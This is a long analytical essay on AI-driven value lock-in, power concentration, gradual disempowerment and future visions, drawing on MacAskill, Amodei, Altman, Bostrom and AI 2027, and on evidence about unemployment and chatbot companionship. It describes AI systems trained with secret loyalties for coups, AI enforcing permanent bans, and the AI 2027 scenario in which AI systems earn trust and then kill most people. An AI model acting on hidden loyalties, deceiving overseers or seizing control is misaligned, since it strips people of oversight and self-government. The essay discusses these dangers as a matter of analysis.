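Jefferson thought later generations' power to repeal a law was no substitute for an expiry date, because factions, bribery and unequal representation can stop a majority from using that power.

In his reply, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison pointed out that some debts, such as money borrowed to repel an invasion, benefit the people who inherit them. He also feared violent struggles over property whenever the laws were about to lapse. He preferred to assume that people who don't object to a law have tacitly agreed to it, though he welcomed Jefferson's principle as a curb on unjust burdens.

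Advanced AI could upset both men's reasoning. Jefferson's 19 years depend on how fast people die. At the death rate in Bostrom's model, the same rule would let a generation bind everyone born in the next nine centuries. Madison's tacit agreement means something only if later people are able to object, and a government with advanced AI might be able to make sure that they never want to. (Those people might also owe their existence to the arrangement, which raises the non-identity problem again.)

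### How AI could remove the limits on rulers

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that institutions run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) could pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and possibly trillions. AGI here means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. The philosopher William MacAskill builds on their work in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), where he stresses that the rulers of a locked-in society might be able to change it but would not.

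A government might want to ban a religion forever, but its leaders will die, and their successors may not share their aims. AI could remove this limit by helping to cure ageing, or by imitating a leader so closely that the imitation could govern in his place. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying himself in the 1950s until every member of the Politburo, the police and the army was a copy of him.

The government's aims may also drift, because judges reinterpret old laws and a ruler who lived for centuries could change his mind. But the government could train an AI system to enforce the ban, store copies of it in several places, and use the original to check every later version. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means, rather than asking the Supreme Court. The copies would also protect against accidents. If each of eleven copies had a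 1% chance of failing in any year, independently of the others, and technicians replaced failed copies every year, more than half would fail in the same year only about once in two billion years.

People can refuse to carry out orders. When hardliners tried to seize power in the Soviet Union in August 1991, special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Robot soldiers might never refuse an order from whoever controlled their training.

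Enforcement can fail as well, because people can worship in secret. A crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, lasted from 1209 to 1229 and killed about 200,000 of them, but the sect did not disappear from Europe until the following century. AI systems could prevent such secrecy by reading every message and watching every home.

Rival countries and new inventions have brought down many governments that were secure at home. A single power that dominated the world would have no rivals. If little were ever left to invent, no invention would bring it down either.

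All of this requires alignment to work extremely well. A government that entrusted its police to a subtly misaligned system might make permanent something it did not want. Copying a system also preserves its goals without showing how to apply them to situations that nobody foresaw, such as a digital mind that invents a similar religion. A hidden flaw in the original would exist in all eleven copies, so their failures would not be independent.

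Rulers wouldn't need the means of permanent control at the start, however. MacAskill describes leaders who can hold power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". This leads to permanent control only if their position keeps getting safer. With a 10% risk of losing power in each period, they would have a 35% chance of lasting ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and would eventually lose power. If the risk started at 10% and halved with each period, they would have about an 81% chance of keeping power forever.

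### Power, property and trained values

The clearest danger is that a small group uses AI to take over a state. *Here Are The Pathways* describes several ways this could happen, including that an army's AI systems might openly answer to one leader, or that a developer might give them a secret loyalty that nobody notices until the coup begins. In experiments, researchers have already trained language models with hidden behaviour of this kind. MacAskill adds that the people most likely to seize such power are unusually likely to be narcissistic or sadistic, so an AI-enabled dictatorship could be much worse than rule by an average person.

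People could also make the current distribution of wealth permanent. Suppose Ada inherits a million dollars in AI company shares and Ben inherits nothing. Today Ben can work and save. If AI did nearly all paid work, he would depend on what Ada or a government gave him, and his great-grandchildren would be in the same position.

Space settlement could greatly extend this inequality. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claims them first could keep them indefinitely. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies, so a race to claim them could begin soon after AI transforms industry. Auctioning star systems would avoid a race, but they would go to whoever was richest at the time.

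AI companies also choose which values to train their systems to hold. These choices are not permanent yet. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude on a written constitution and has already revised it. But MacAskill thinks most future beings will probably be AI systems, and that parents may one day be able to choose their children's preferences too. If Europeans in 1700 had been able to do this, many would have made their children comfortable with slavery. The physicist Max Planck thought science advances mainly because older scientists die and younger ones hold better views. If moral progress works the same way, designing each new generation to agree with the last could end it.

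A dictator who could design his subjects would hardly need to watch them, because they would sincerely support him. By Madison's test, they would have consented to his rule.

### Losing control without a coup

People could lose control of the future even if nobody tried to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to take part, and that AI could end this need.

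The economic step begins when a company replaces its staff with cheaper AI. Its rivals have to do the same or lose business. People lose their wages and much of their influence as customers, so more companies produce for other AI-run companies. Managers who insist on approving every decision slow their companies down, so managers hand over decisions to AI as well as work.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet their basic needs. As an invented example, suppose people own 90% of all capital, and AI-run funds that no person controls hold the rest. People spend some of their returns, so their capital grows by 4% a year, while the funds reinvest everything and grow by 6%. After a century, people would be 50 times richer but own only 57% of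 the total. After two centuries, they would own 17%. Relative disempowerment could then become absolute, because the funds could eventually outbid people for land and electricity.

In the cultural step, AI removes a limit on which ideas can spread. In the past, an ideology that persuaded its followers to stop working and stop having children would soon have run out of followers. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas could keep such an ideology going anyway. People might also spend so much time with AI friends and advisers that they form most of their opinions in those conversations.

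Governments with advanced AI could stop depending on their citizens. A government now needs people to pay taxes, fight wars and run offices, which gives them some power to bargain. If it could tax AI companies and use AI police, it could ignore a general strike. Many governments that live mainly on oil revenue already depend little on taxpayers and are undemocratic, although Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

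As companies, news media and governments come to rely on AI instead of people, each change makes the others harder to reverse. Companies that don't need workers can spend their profits lobbying against taxes, and AI-written news can persuade voters that human judgement is inefficient. A government that depends on revenue from AI has little reason to slow AI down.

The process could start while people still appeared to be in charge. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems working alone. If the teams that adopt their assistants' judgements outperform everyone else, important work could gradually stop reflecting human values even though people still approved it.

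Delegating tasks to AI does not by itself disempower people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts a loss of human influence as permanent only if people have no realistic means of regaining it. A town council that lets an AI system run its buses has lost nothing important if it can still change the routes or end the contract.

David Duvenaud, who helped write the 2025 paper, puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%, according to Wilbin. Doom here means the destruction of much of what humanity values, and Duvenaud thinks it could happen even if researchers solve alignment.

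#### Would the owners lose control too?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* bases its main objection on the point that people who own capital would still have an income after wages disappeared. AI systems could invest on their owners' behalf, and competition gives owners no reason to let the systems keep the money. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them heavily. People with money would also decide which films and ideas found an audience.

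The same critic finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies could lose control if alignment worked, because truthful AI advisers would warn them and a few dozen people should be able to agree on how to avoid it. The critic guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

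This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone would lose influence, but most people not yet born would not be among the few dozen who kept it. If a small class of owners stayed in control for centuries, nearly everyone in later generations would be as powerless as Kulveit and colleagues fear, though their rulers would be human.

The critic also argues that people would have time to respond, because a gradual problem becomes visible before it becomes severe. Millions of AI systems could use that time to improve alignment, so AI that was only slightly misaligned might be corrected. This is plausible early on, but later people would be trying to recover control after losing the wages, strikes and votes that once gave them influence. Many might not want to recover it if their AI systems kept them comfortable. The critic concedes a similar risk, that people may come to prefer flattering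 AI advisers that play down the danger.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. A war that destroyed chip factories or a public revolt against unemployment could halt it. But an interruption would help later generations only if people used it to regain control before progress resumed.

Finally, the critic argues that handing decisions to AI might be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent and a well-aligned system might govern much better. People would still have good reason to keep the power to take decisions back, since they might discover only afterwards that the system was less well aligned than they thought.

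### How good a surviving future would be

Lock-in matters for a further reason, which MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, sets out in a simple formula:

expected value of the future = chance of surviving × value of the future if we survive.

A future in which humanity survives has a value between 0, if it is no better than extinction, and 1, if it is the best people could realistically achieve. To illustrate, MacAskill uses an 80% chance of survival and a value of 0.1, which gives an expected value of 0.08. Making survival certain would raise the expected value to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Keeping the chance of survival at 80% but raising the future's value to 1 would raise the expected value to 0.8, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much.

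Nobody can do either completely. On the same figures, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.1 points to the expected value, and raising the quality of the future by one point adds 0.8, though the second might be more than eight times as hard to do.

The comparison depends heavily on the 10% figure, which reflects MacAskill's view that the best futures are a narrow target people would have to aim for. A future worth 10% could still be far better than the present. If survivors could instead expect 80% of the best possible value, ensuring survival and making the future perfect would each add 16 points.

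Survival has no special priority in the formula, because the product is zero if either the chance of survival or the value of the future is zero. A better argument for putting survival first is that survivors can improve a bad future later, while nobody can correct extinction. MacAskill answers that later people might have no chance to improve anything if the first people to control advanced AI could fix their values permanently, which is called lock-in.

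MacAskill also doubts that human extinction would leave our part of the universe empty. If people died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would settle here. Together, these estimates imply roughly a 25% chance of emptiness, so if the replacements lived as well as people would have, preventing extinction would be worth about 75% less than it seems. That conclusion assumes that it doesn't matter who lives in the future, so anyone who wants humanity to have descendants would reject it.

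Another advantage of survival as a goal is that people agree on what it means. Because they disagree about what the best future would be, a campaign to improve the quality of the future might only make it more like the one the campaigners prefer.

### Permanent rules and open choices

Some lasting rules would benefit later generations. Hardly anyone wants to leave people in 2300 free to bring back slavery, and one lapse in a ban on engineered pathogens could kill everyone. Two countries might avoid a war if both built their military AI to obey a treaty, although each would need a reliable way to inspect the other's systems. People may think it reckless not to entrench their values, MacAskill notes, because fascists might otherwise take over one day, but fascists could use the same argument to entrench their own values against democracy.

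Germany's constitution forbids amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, but a separate article allows the German people to replace the whole document. A rule that binds later generations is easier to justify if it protects their ability to make their own choices.

Even rules that seem safe to make permanent can go wrong. Under "one person, one vote", for example, digital minds could outvote humans if they had the vote and became more numerous.

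Expiry dates are the oldest proposal for keeping choices open. A law that gave an AI system emergency powers could end after five years unless a new parliament renewed it. This would put the burden on those who wanted to keep the powers, as Jefferson intended. The expiry date would fail as a safeguard if the system's controllers could pressure parliament into renewing the law. Madison's warning that expiring laws could leave gaps would also apply to any rule that has to work all the time, such as a ban on pathogens.

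*Here Are The Pathways* recommends limiting surveillance and testing AI systems for secret loyalties before deployment. However, auditors might miss a well-hidden loyalty, and they could do little about an open one that the president had ordered.

A country could keep human judges, military officers and others in posts where refusal matters. This would preserve the protection that helped in 1991, but a rival whose AI commanders decided in seconds would have an advantage in war. Governments could also give every citizen a share of AI companies, so that people like Ben had their own income. The shares would give citizens little influence if they could sell them in a bad year, or if the companies ignored small shareholders.

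Countries could agree to put off irreversible decisions, including claims to other star systems. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill warns that the actions he suggests are only possibilities that nobody has examined in depth. A single country that broke such an agreement could gain a permanent lead. Preventing that might require a world authority strong enough to stop every launch, and later generations would then need some way to remove the authority.

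## Daily life in the futures people describe

Whether a lasting arrangement would be good for later generations depends on what life under it would be like. Several well-known writers have described life after a great technological change, and one of the first was an economist writing during the Great Depression.

### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

John Maynard Keynes wrote the first version of *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) in 1928 for a lecture at a boys' school, according to The Japan Times (2024). He predicted that within a hundred years the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high. Because growth compounds, that requires living standards to rise by only 1.4% to 2.1% a year.

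Keynes thought that if there were no major wars and no major population growth, people might soon satisfy their absolute needs, which they feel whatever their neighbours have. Relative needs, which people satisfy only by getting ahead of others, might have no limit. He suggested sharing out the remaining work in three-hour shifts, or 15 hours a week, mainly because people would be unhappy with nothing to do.

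Average incomes in Britain and the United States have grown since 1930 by an amount within the range Keynes predicted, even though a world war began within ten years and the world's population has quadrupled. His prediction about work was wrong. Working hours stopped falling in the 1980s, and most of the productivity gains since then have gone to the well-off, according to Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*.

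Unequal pay helps explain why a cleaner can't afford to work 15 hours a week. But many surgeons and lawyers could afford it, and they often work very long hours. Keynes's idea of relative needs may explain their hours better, because a couple who want a house near the best school have to outbid other couples who also work full time.

Keynes expected leisure to be hard on people and feared a general "nervous breakdown". His evidence was the unhappiness of the wives of well-off men, who no longer had to cook and mend but had found nothing they liked better. This is weak evidence about leisure, because those women also had few careers open to them.

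In "Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren," Keynes admired people who enjoy things directly instead of always working for some later benefit. He mocked the man who loves neither his cat nor its kittens, but only the kittens' kittens. He qualified this by writing that people would have to go on saving and striving for at least another hundred years so that later people could stop. He didn't discuss how long those later people would live or how they would bring up children.

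### What the heads of AI companies hope for

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies. He guesses that it could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. It might eliminate most cancer, cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan to 150. He hopes his friends' children will grow up to think of disease the way we think of scurvy.

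Amodei gets to 150 by reasoning that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, so another century of progress might double it again. But as he acknowledges, the earlier gain came mostly from preventing deaths in childhood. Another doubling would require slowing ageing itself. Existing drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50%, and a 50% increase on 75 years would be only about 112.

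If people lived to 150 and the population stayed at eight billion, there would be about 53 million births a year, roughly half as many as with today's lifespans. Amodei expects parents to screen embryos for disease and to have full control over reproduction, but he doesn't discuss this effect on births, how many children parents would want, or what school would be like.

Life would still depend on where someone was born. Amodei guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach the poorest countries within five to ten years. His "dream scenario" for poor countries is economic growth of 20% a year. At that rate, income per person in sub-Saharan Africa would rise from about $2,000 now to roughly $12,400 in ten years, close to China's level today.

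Amodei expects people to keep working at first by doing the parts of each job that AI can't do. Eventually AI may become so capable and cheap that most people can't earn a living. He thinks a large basic income might be a small part of the answer. He also mentions an economy of AI systems that give people resources for whatever the systems judge worth rewarding. Everyone's income would then depend on the systems' judgement, even if that judgement ultimately came from human values. He admits that all these ideas have many possible problems.

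He worries less about purpose. He enjoys swimming and video games even though other people are much better at them, and he thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, so he wants a coalition of democracies to stay ahead in developing it.

Altman (2025) describes a more familiar future in *The Gentle Singularity*. He expects people in the 2030s to still love their families, play games and swim in lakes, although whole classes of jobs will disappear. He wants superintelligence to be cheap and widely available, and doesn't want any person, company or country to control too much of it. He doesn't discuss how long people will live, what childhood will be like or whether people will have children. In other posts from 2025, he looks forward to more time with families and suggests that AI could provide a personal tutor for every student.

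Altman writes that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of us have fake jobs. He hopes jobs a thousand years from now will look very fake to us, and is sure they will feel important to the people doing them. But he doesn't consider how such jobs would affect workers' bargaining power. Workers gain nothing by threatening to stop unless someone would miss their work. A wedding photographer has that leverage, even though her job might puzzle the farmer, because her customers would be upset if she didn't turn up.

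In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, a blog post replying to Altman, Zvi mainly objects that Altman is trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when, by default, it won't be. Altman does call for solving the alignment problem first, but he describes family life only in a future where someone has solved it.

### Two endings and a plan

In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues predict the next few years in the form of a story with two endings. They hope that what they describe doesn't happen.

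In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the more hopeful of its two endings, developers build an aligned superintelligence in 2028. By 2029 robots are common, and basic income and foreign aid have ended poverty. Some people do makeshift government jobs, while others live on the basic income. Many are happy enough buying things, and some turn to religion. Everyone has enough, but people with the right AI investments are far richer, and Manhattan penthouses are further than ever out of the average person's reach. People can ask a superintelligent adviser on their phones about their life plans, and it tries to answer honestly "except on certain topics".

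In one ending of *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, a committee of ten to twenty government officials and technology executives controls the AI systems. The scenario leaves open whether the committee keeps its power or gives it up to Congress and perhaps the public, so Rodriguez and Cox are a little too bleak when they say that *AI 2027* ended in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. People start to settle the solar system in this ending, but its main text doesn't mention births, schools or how long people live.

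Life is also comfortable for a while in the race ending of *AI 2027*. In 2029 people realise that they are obsolete. Some managers keep pretending to manage, and other people relax on a luxurious basic income. People trust the AI systems more with every week that passes without treachery, and someone living then might be unable to tell which ending she was in. In 2030 the systems spray the Earth with chemicals that kill most people within hours, and drones hunt down the survivors, according to The Week's *The god in the machine*.

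In 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a scenario that it recommends. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They use the time to solve alignment, spread power widely and keep the changes reversible, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary.

Even with the delay, the economy would grow by about 85% a year by 2032–33, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. At that rate, it would grow eightfold in about three and a half years, which Keynes thought might take a century. Kokotajlo's group gives the plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. He told Lawfare that the scenario is deliberately a bit optimistic, because it assumes that the government does what his group recommends.

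### Purpose in a solved world

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom supposes that people develop superintelligence safely and use it well, and asks what would give life meaning in such a "solved world". Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* points out that in most earlier utopias, people still fall ill and go without things, but they have good free health care and a government that shares resources fairly.

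Bostrom distinguishes between having no need to work, which he calls shallow redundancy, and having no need to do anything at all, which he calls deep redundancy. A pensioner today is roughly in the first position, since she doesn't have to earn money but must still exercise to stay fit and study if she wants to speak Italian. In deep redundancy, she wouldn't need to do those things either. In examples from the blogger Smith, a pill could keep her fitter than the gym does, and her teeth would be clean before she thought of brushing them. A machine might even give her fluent Italian overnight.

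Bostrom considers shallow redundancy, the loss of jobs, the easier problem, and pensioners and children show that people can live well without a job. Deep redundancy removes the practical reason for almost any effort. Someone who runs every morning for her health would have to ask whether she would still run if she could stay healthy without it. She might say she enjoys running, but a drug could give her the same enjoyment.

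Bostrom considers several things that could still make such a life worthwhile, including appreciating beauty, doing things that are rewarding in themselves, and having social and cultural significance, according to Shortform's *PDF Summary*. The book also discusses pleasure, and artificial purposes that people adopt to have something to aim for. Golfers, for example, agree to get a ball into a hole using only clubs, although carrying it there would be easier.

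Pleasure would be easy to supply, but few people would choose a life of nothing else. Artificial purposes seem to satisfy people in games. Computers have been better than the world chess champion for decades, and people still enjoy playing. But today's chess players also have families to support and friends who need help moving house. Nobody knows whether games would satisfy people who had no one depending on them.

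Social significance may be the most promising source of purpose in a solved world, because some things have value only if a particular person does them. A machine might play the piano better than a man's daughter, but he wants to hear his daughter. Raising children could give people purpose in the same way, as long as children preferred their own parents to a very patient robot. If few children were born, fewer people would have this source of purpose.

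A reviewer quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* complains that Bostrom surveys the possible answers about purpose and then runs out of time on page 427 without choosing one. Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024) also describes him as fairly cautious about endorsing particular features of utopia. His caution is sensible, since nobody has lived in a solved world, but it makes the book less useful to anyone deciding what kind of future to aim for.

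The writer Calum Chace doubts that the world could ever be solved, because every challenge people have overcome so far has revealed new ones. He prefers to imagine a very good world that gets slightly better each day. He may be right, but new problems would give people something to do only if someone needed their help, and AI could solve those problems too.

Bostrom also supposes that technology could make human nature completely changeable, so that people could remove their capacity for boredom. A woman who had altered herself to find her wallpaper endlessly fascinating would have no complaints, but few people today would want to become her.

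### The visions side by side

In this table, "silent" means that the text doesn't address the question, and a dash makes no claim either way.

| Vision | Length of life | Work | Who owns what | Who decides | Childhood and family | Purpose | Births afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keynes | Silent | 15 hours a week | Wealth matters less; owners not specified | Experts handle economic matters | Silent on childhood | The art of living well | Assumes no important population growth |
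| Amodei | 150 years, perhaps more | Eventually may not pay | Unsettled; perhaps basic income | Democracies, he hopes | Little disease; silent on school | Relationships and hard projects | Assumes births; silent on numbers |
| Altman | Silent | New jobs that look fake to us | Wide access to superintelligence | Society sets broad limits | Families still matter; silent on childhood | Other people, creative work | Silent |
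| Bostrom | – | None needed | – | – | – | Beauty, activity, culture and more | – |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | Many cures; silent on lifespan | Makeshift jobs or none | Enough for all, vast wealth for some | A committee, perhaps later the public | Silent | Consumption, religion or other personal answers | Silent, though people settle space |
| *AI 2027*, race | Nearly all die in 2030 | Pretence or none | Luxurious basic income until 2030 | AI systems | Ends in 2030 | No later people | None |
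| *AI 2040* | – | – | Power spread widely | Governments, by agreement | – | – | – |

Children are almost absent from these futures. This is partly because most of the authors look only a few years ahead. Amodei describes the first five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, Altman mostly describes the 2030s, and the story in *AI 2027* ends around 2030. Nearly all the adults in those years have already been born. Keynes looked a century ahead, but he wrote about his generation's grandchildren only as adults. Neither he, Amodei nor Altman asks whether people with so much freedom would still want children. Only the race ending clearly shows a future without people. (Amodei set out to describe what could go right, and he turned to the dangers in a later essay, as Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, notes.)

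### One life on three paths

The following illustration, which is not a forecast, imagines a girl called Ines, born in 2060, on three different paths. On the first, people control AI and share its benefits. On the second, a few people own it. On the third, AI systems rule and keep people comfortable, but nobody can influence them. The visions supply her circumstances, while her hobbies and the dates are invented. (Strictly, a different girl would be born on each path.)

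#### At school in 2070

In every scenario, Ines has an AI tutor at age ten. This detail is based on Altman's view that AI could provide one for every student. None of her classmates has a serious inherited disease, because their parents screened embryos, as Amodei expects.

In one imagined future where people control AI, a schoolgirl spends the afternoon singing and arguing about what humanity should become. Keynes feared that few people would know how to enjoy leisure, so her school teaches it. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Augmented intelligence can inspire humanity to significantly upgrade everything*, one expert hopes that people all over the world will be having such arguments by 2040.

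If a few people own AI, the tutor explains fractions just as well, but it changes the subject when Ines asks who controls it, much like the phone adviser in the slowdown ending.

In a future where AI systems rule, half the classrooms are empty, and in the others a human teacher repeats what an AI tutor has already taught, like the managers in the race ending who pretend to manage. An expert in Imagining the Digital Future's *Algorithms used to align AIs with their human principals don't work 100%* warns that people could lose control of the world without noticing and "gradually dwindle in number".

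#### A year of adult life, 2095

At thirty-five, Ines has enough to live on whichever path she is on. If people control AI, she doesn't need a job for income or self-respect, as the hopeful expert predicts. She repairs boats fifteen hours a week because, as Keynes expected, she is happier with some work. She spends the summer trying to cycle up a mountain faster, one of Amodei's examples of a worthwhile challenge. In the autumn she votes to let AI help judges in her region, an idea Amodei also suggests. Voters can reverse the decision if they dislike the results, in keeping with the aims of *AI 2040*.

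If a few people own AI, the government gives a woman a makeshift job, as in the slowdown ending of AI 2027. Her basic income pays for food, holidays and a comfortable flat on the edge of the city, but she will never be able to afford one in the centre. She votes, but a small committee decides what the AI systems do.

If AI systems rule, her income is larger. The systems set it according to what they think is worth rewarding, as in one of the economies Amodei considers. Smith's pill keeps her fit. Robots build a footbridge within a week when she and her neighbours ask for one. The next year they ask the systems to reopen a school, and the systems refuse. They have nobody to appeal to, because political institutions stopped representing people long ago, as in the race ending.

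#### Old age

If people control AI and Amodei is right about lifespans, Ines is healthy at 120 and can expect to live another thirty years. She has known her great-grandchildren as adults. If the population is steady, about 12% of people are under eighteen, compared with about 25% at today's life expectancy.

If a few people own AI, Ines's old age depends on the price of medicine. Amodei expects markets to make new treatments cheap, as they did with mobile phones. Imagining the Digital Future's *Will AI amplify or reverse trajectories we are now riding* is less hopeful, and predicts that by 2040 AI will have changed life for those who can afford expensive health care. If the treatments for ageing stay expensive, Ines dies at ninety, while her landlord, who is the same age and can afford them, keeps the building for another sixty years.

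If AI systems rule, she may also live comfortably to 120, but only if the systems keep looking after people. She has trusted them all her life, as people did until 2030 in the race ending. If the population has kept shrinking, she has no great-grandchildren, and the youngest person on her street is seventy.

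## What present evidence suggests about those lives

Amodei thinks people could live well without paid work, and Altman expects family life to continue much as before, with an AI tutor for every student. Nobody can yet test these hopes on people born in 2060, but researchers have studied adults without jobs for almost a century and have recently run large trials of chatbots as companions and tutors.

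### Life without a job

Marienthal, a small town 25 km south of Vienna, lost its only factory in 1930. Unemployment affected about three-quarters of its families when a team led by the social scientist Paul Lazarsfeld studied the town from November 1931 to May 1932, according to the University of Graz's *The Marienthal Study*. The Social Democratic leader Otto Bauer had suggested the project to settle an argument about whether long unemployment makes workers apathetic or revolutionary, according to Marcus's *Austria*. The researchers found resignation and less interest in politics. In their book, Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel described people who no longer used even the few opportunities they had left.

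The people of Marienthal were also very poor. Lazarsfeld reported that they lived on about one schilling a day, or five pence, and that half of their suppers were coffee and a little bread. Relief payments shrank the longer someone was out of work. The study therefore can't separate the effects of idleness from those of poverty, and in most of the hopeful futures people without jobs would have plenty of money.

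Retirement makes it possible to study some of these losses separately. Someone who retires after years of unemployment still has no job and nowhere to be in the morning. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011), in *Changing Identity*, followed people in a large German survey from 1984 to 2009 and found that the long-term unemployed became more satisfied with their lives when they retired. The increase was around 0.3 points on a 0-to-10 scale, about twice what newlyweds experience, according to Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014). People who retired from a job showed no such increase.

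In the version published in 2014, Hetschko and colleagues attribute the gain to a change in social norms, since society expects able-bodied people of working age, but not pensioners, to have a job. In further checks, they found a larger gain among men than among women, and a larger one still among people who had not chosen when to retire. VoxEU's *How retiring makes unemployed happier* reports that retirement returned life satisfaction to its level before the last spell of unemployment, and concludes that lost identity probably accounts for most of the lasting psychological harm of unemployment. But retirement also ends job applications and rejections, so the change in norms may not explain the whole gain.

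Lottery prizes show what extra money does for people who can keep their jobs. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish players 5 to 22 years after a major draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than similar players, with no evidence that the difference faded over time. Lindqvist and colleagues found that satisfaction with personal finances explained much of this difference. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller. But winners also become richer relative to their neighbours, which wouldn't happen if everyone received the same income from AI.

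Guaranteed-income trials come closer to what AI companies propose. The non-profit OpenResearch, which Altman helped to fund, gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years and a comparison group $50 a month. Those who got $1,000 worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group. They felt less stressed in the first year, but that benefit then faded. In a German trial, the Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen, just over a hundred people who lived alone received €1,200 a month for three years. They worked as much as the comparison group and were more satisfied with their lives. People in both trials knew the payments would end, so they had good reason to keep their jobs.

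| Change | Income | Job | Still expected to work? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The factory in Marienthal closes | Falls sharply | Lost | Yes | Apathy and resignation |
| An unemployed German retires | Pension replaces benefits | None before or after | No | Life satisfaction rises by about 0.3 points |
| An employed German retires | Pension replaces wages | Given up | No | No rise in life satisfaction on average |
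| A Swede wins a large prize | Rises | Winner may keep it | Yes | Lasting rise in life satisfaction |
| An American receives $1,000 a month | Rises for three years | Recipient may keep it | Yes | Less stress at first |

Together these comparisons suggest that much of the harm of unemployment comes from losing money and status. Losing daily structure seems easier to bear, since many people cope well with retirement, which also takes it away. Individual experiences may differ widely from the average, because one man is relieved to leave a job he hated while another misses his colleagues and has no idea how to fill the day.

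None of these studies isolates the effect of purpose. Most pensioners can look back on decades of work and feel they have earned their rest, and many have grandchildren to look after. Someone who had never worked could not feel she had earned her rest through work, but she might not care if nobody she knew had worked either. Aristocrats in earlier centuries were often proud of not working, which suggests the norm Hetschko and colleagues describe can change completely.

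The norm is less likely to disappear if a few people still have important jobs. If a small group owns AI, someone with a makeshift government job might feel much as unemployed people do now, even with a good income. Marienthal also gives some reason to fear that people without work would stop paying attention to politics just as they were losing influence. But pensioners in many rich countries vote more than young workers do, so poverty and hopelessness may have mattered more in Marienthal than the lack of a job.

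### AI companions and loneliness

A conversation with a friendly chatbot can make people feel less lonely for a while. In experiments described by Knowledge at Wharton, one 15-minute talk with a warm, empathetic bot helped about as much as talking to another person. A bot that was helpful but showed no empathy had a small effect, and a useless one had none. The warm bot also helped people who talked to it every day for a week.

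Longer trials have been less encouraging. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment with 296 students in their first term at university. For two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive bot, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by around 9% among those who texted another student. The bot improved students' mood but reduced their loneliness no more than the journal did.

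The chatbot Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, thinks people may need to give support as well as receive it. The comparison somewhat favored the human partners. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that the paired students had briefly met face to face beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations.

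In the largest trial, talking to chatbots made people lonelier. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The study had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. Those who talked to AI found the conversations pleasant, but they also became less satisfied with their lives and ate dinner alone more often.

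The harm may have been small. In their plan for the trial, Fréget and colleagues calculated that 8,000 participants would probably be enough to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, which would move a typical person from the middle of the loneliness ranking to about the 52nd percentile. The trial measured the effect of asking people to confide in AI, and people who choose to do so may react differently.

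Even an AI companion that does no harm can become hard to give up. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a language model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity so that it acted warm and eager for a relationship with some people and cold and formal with others.

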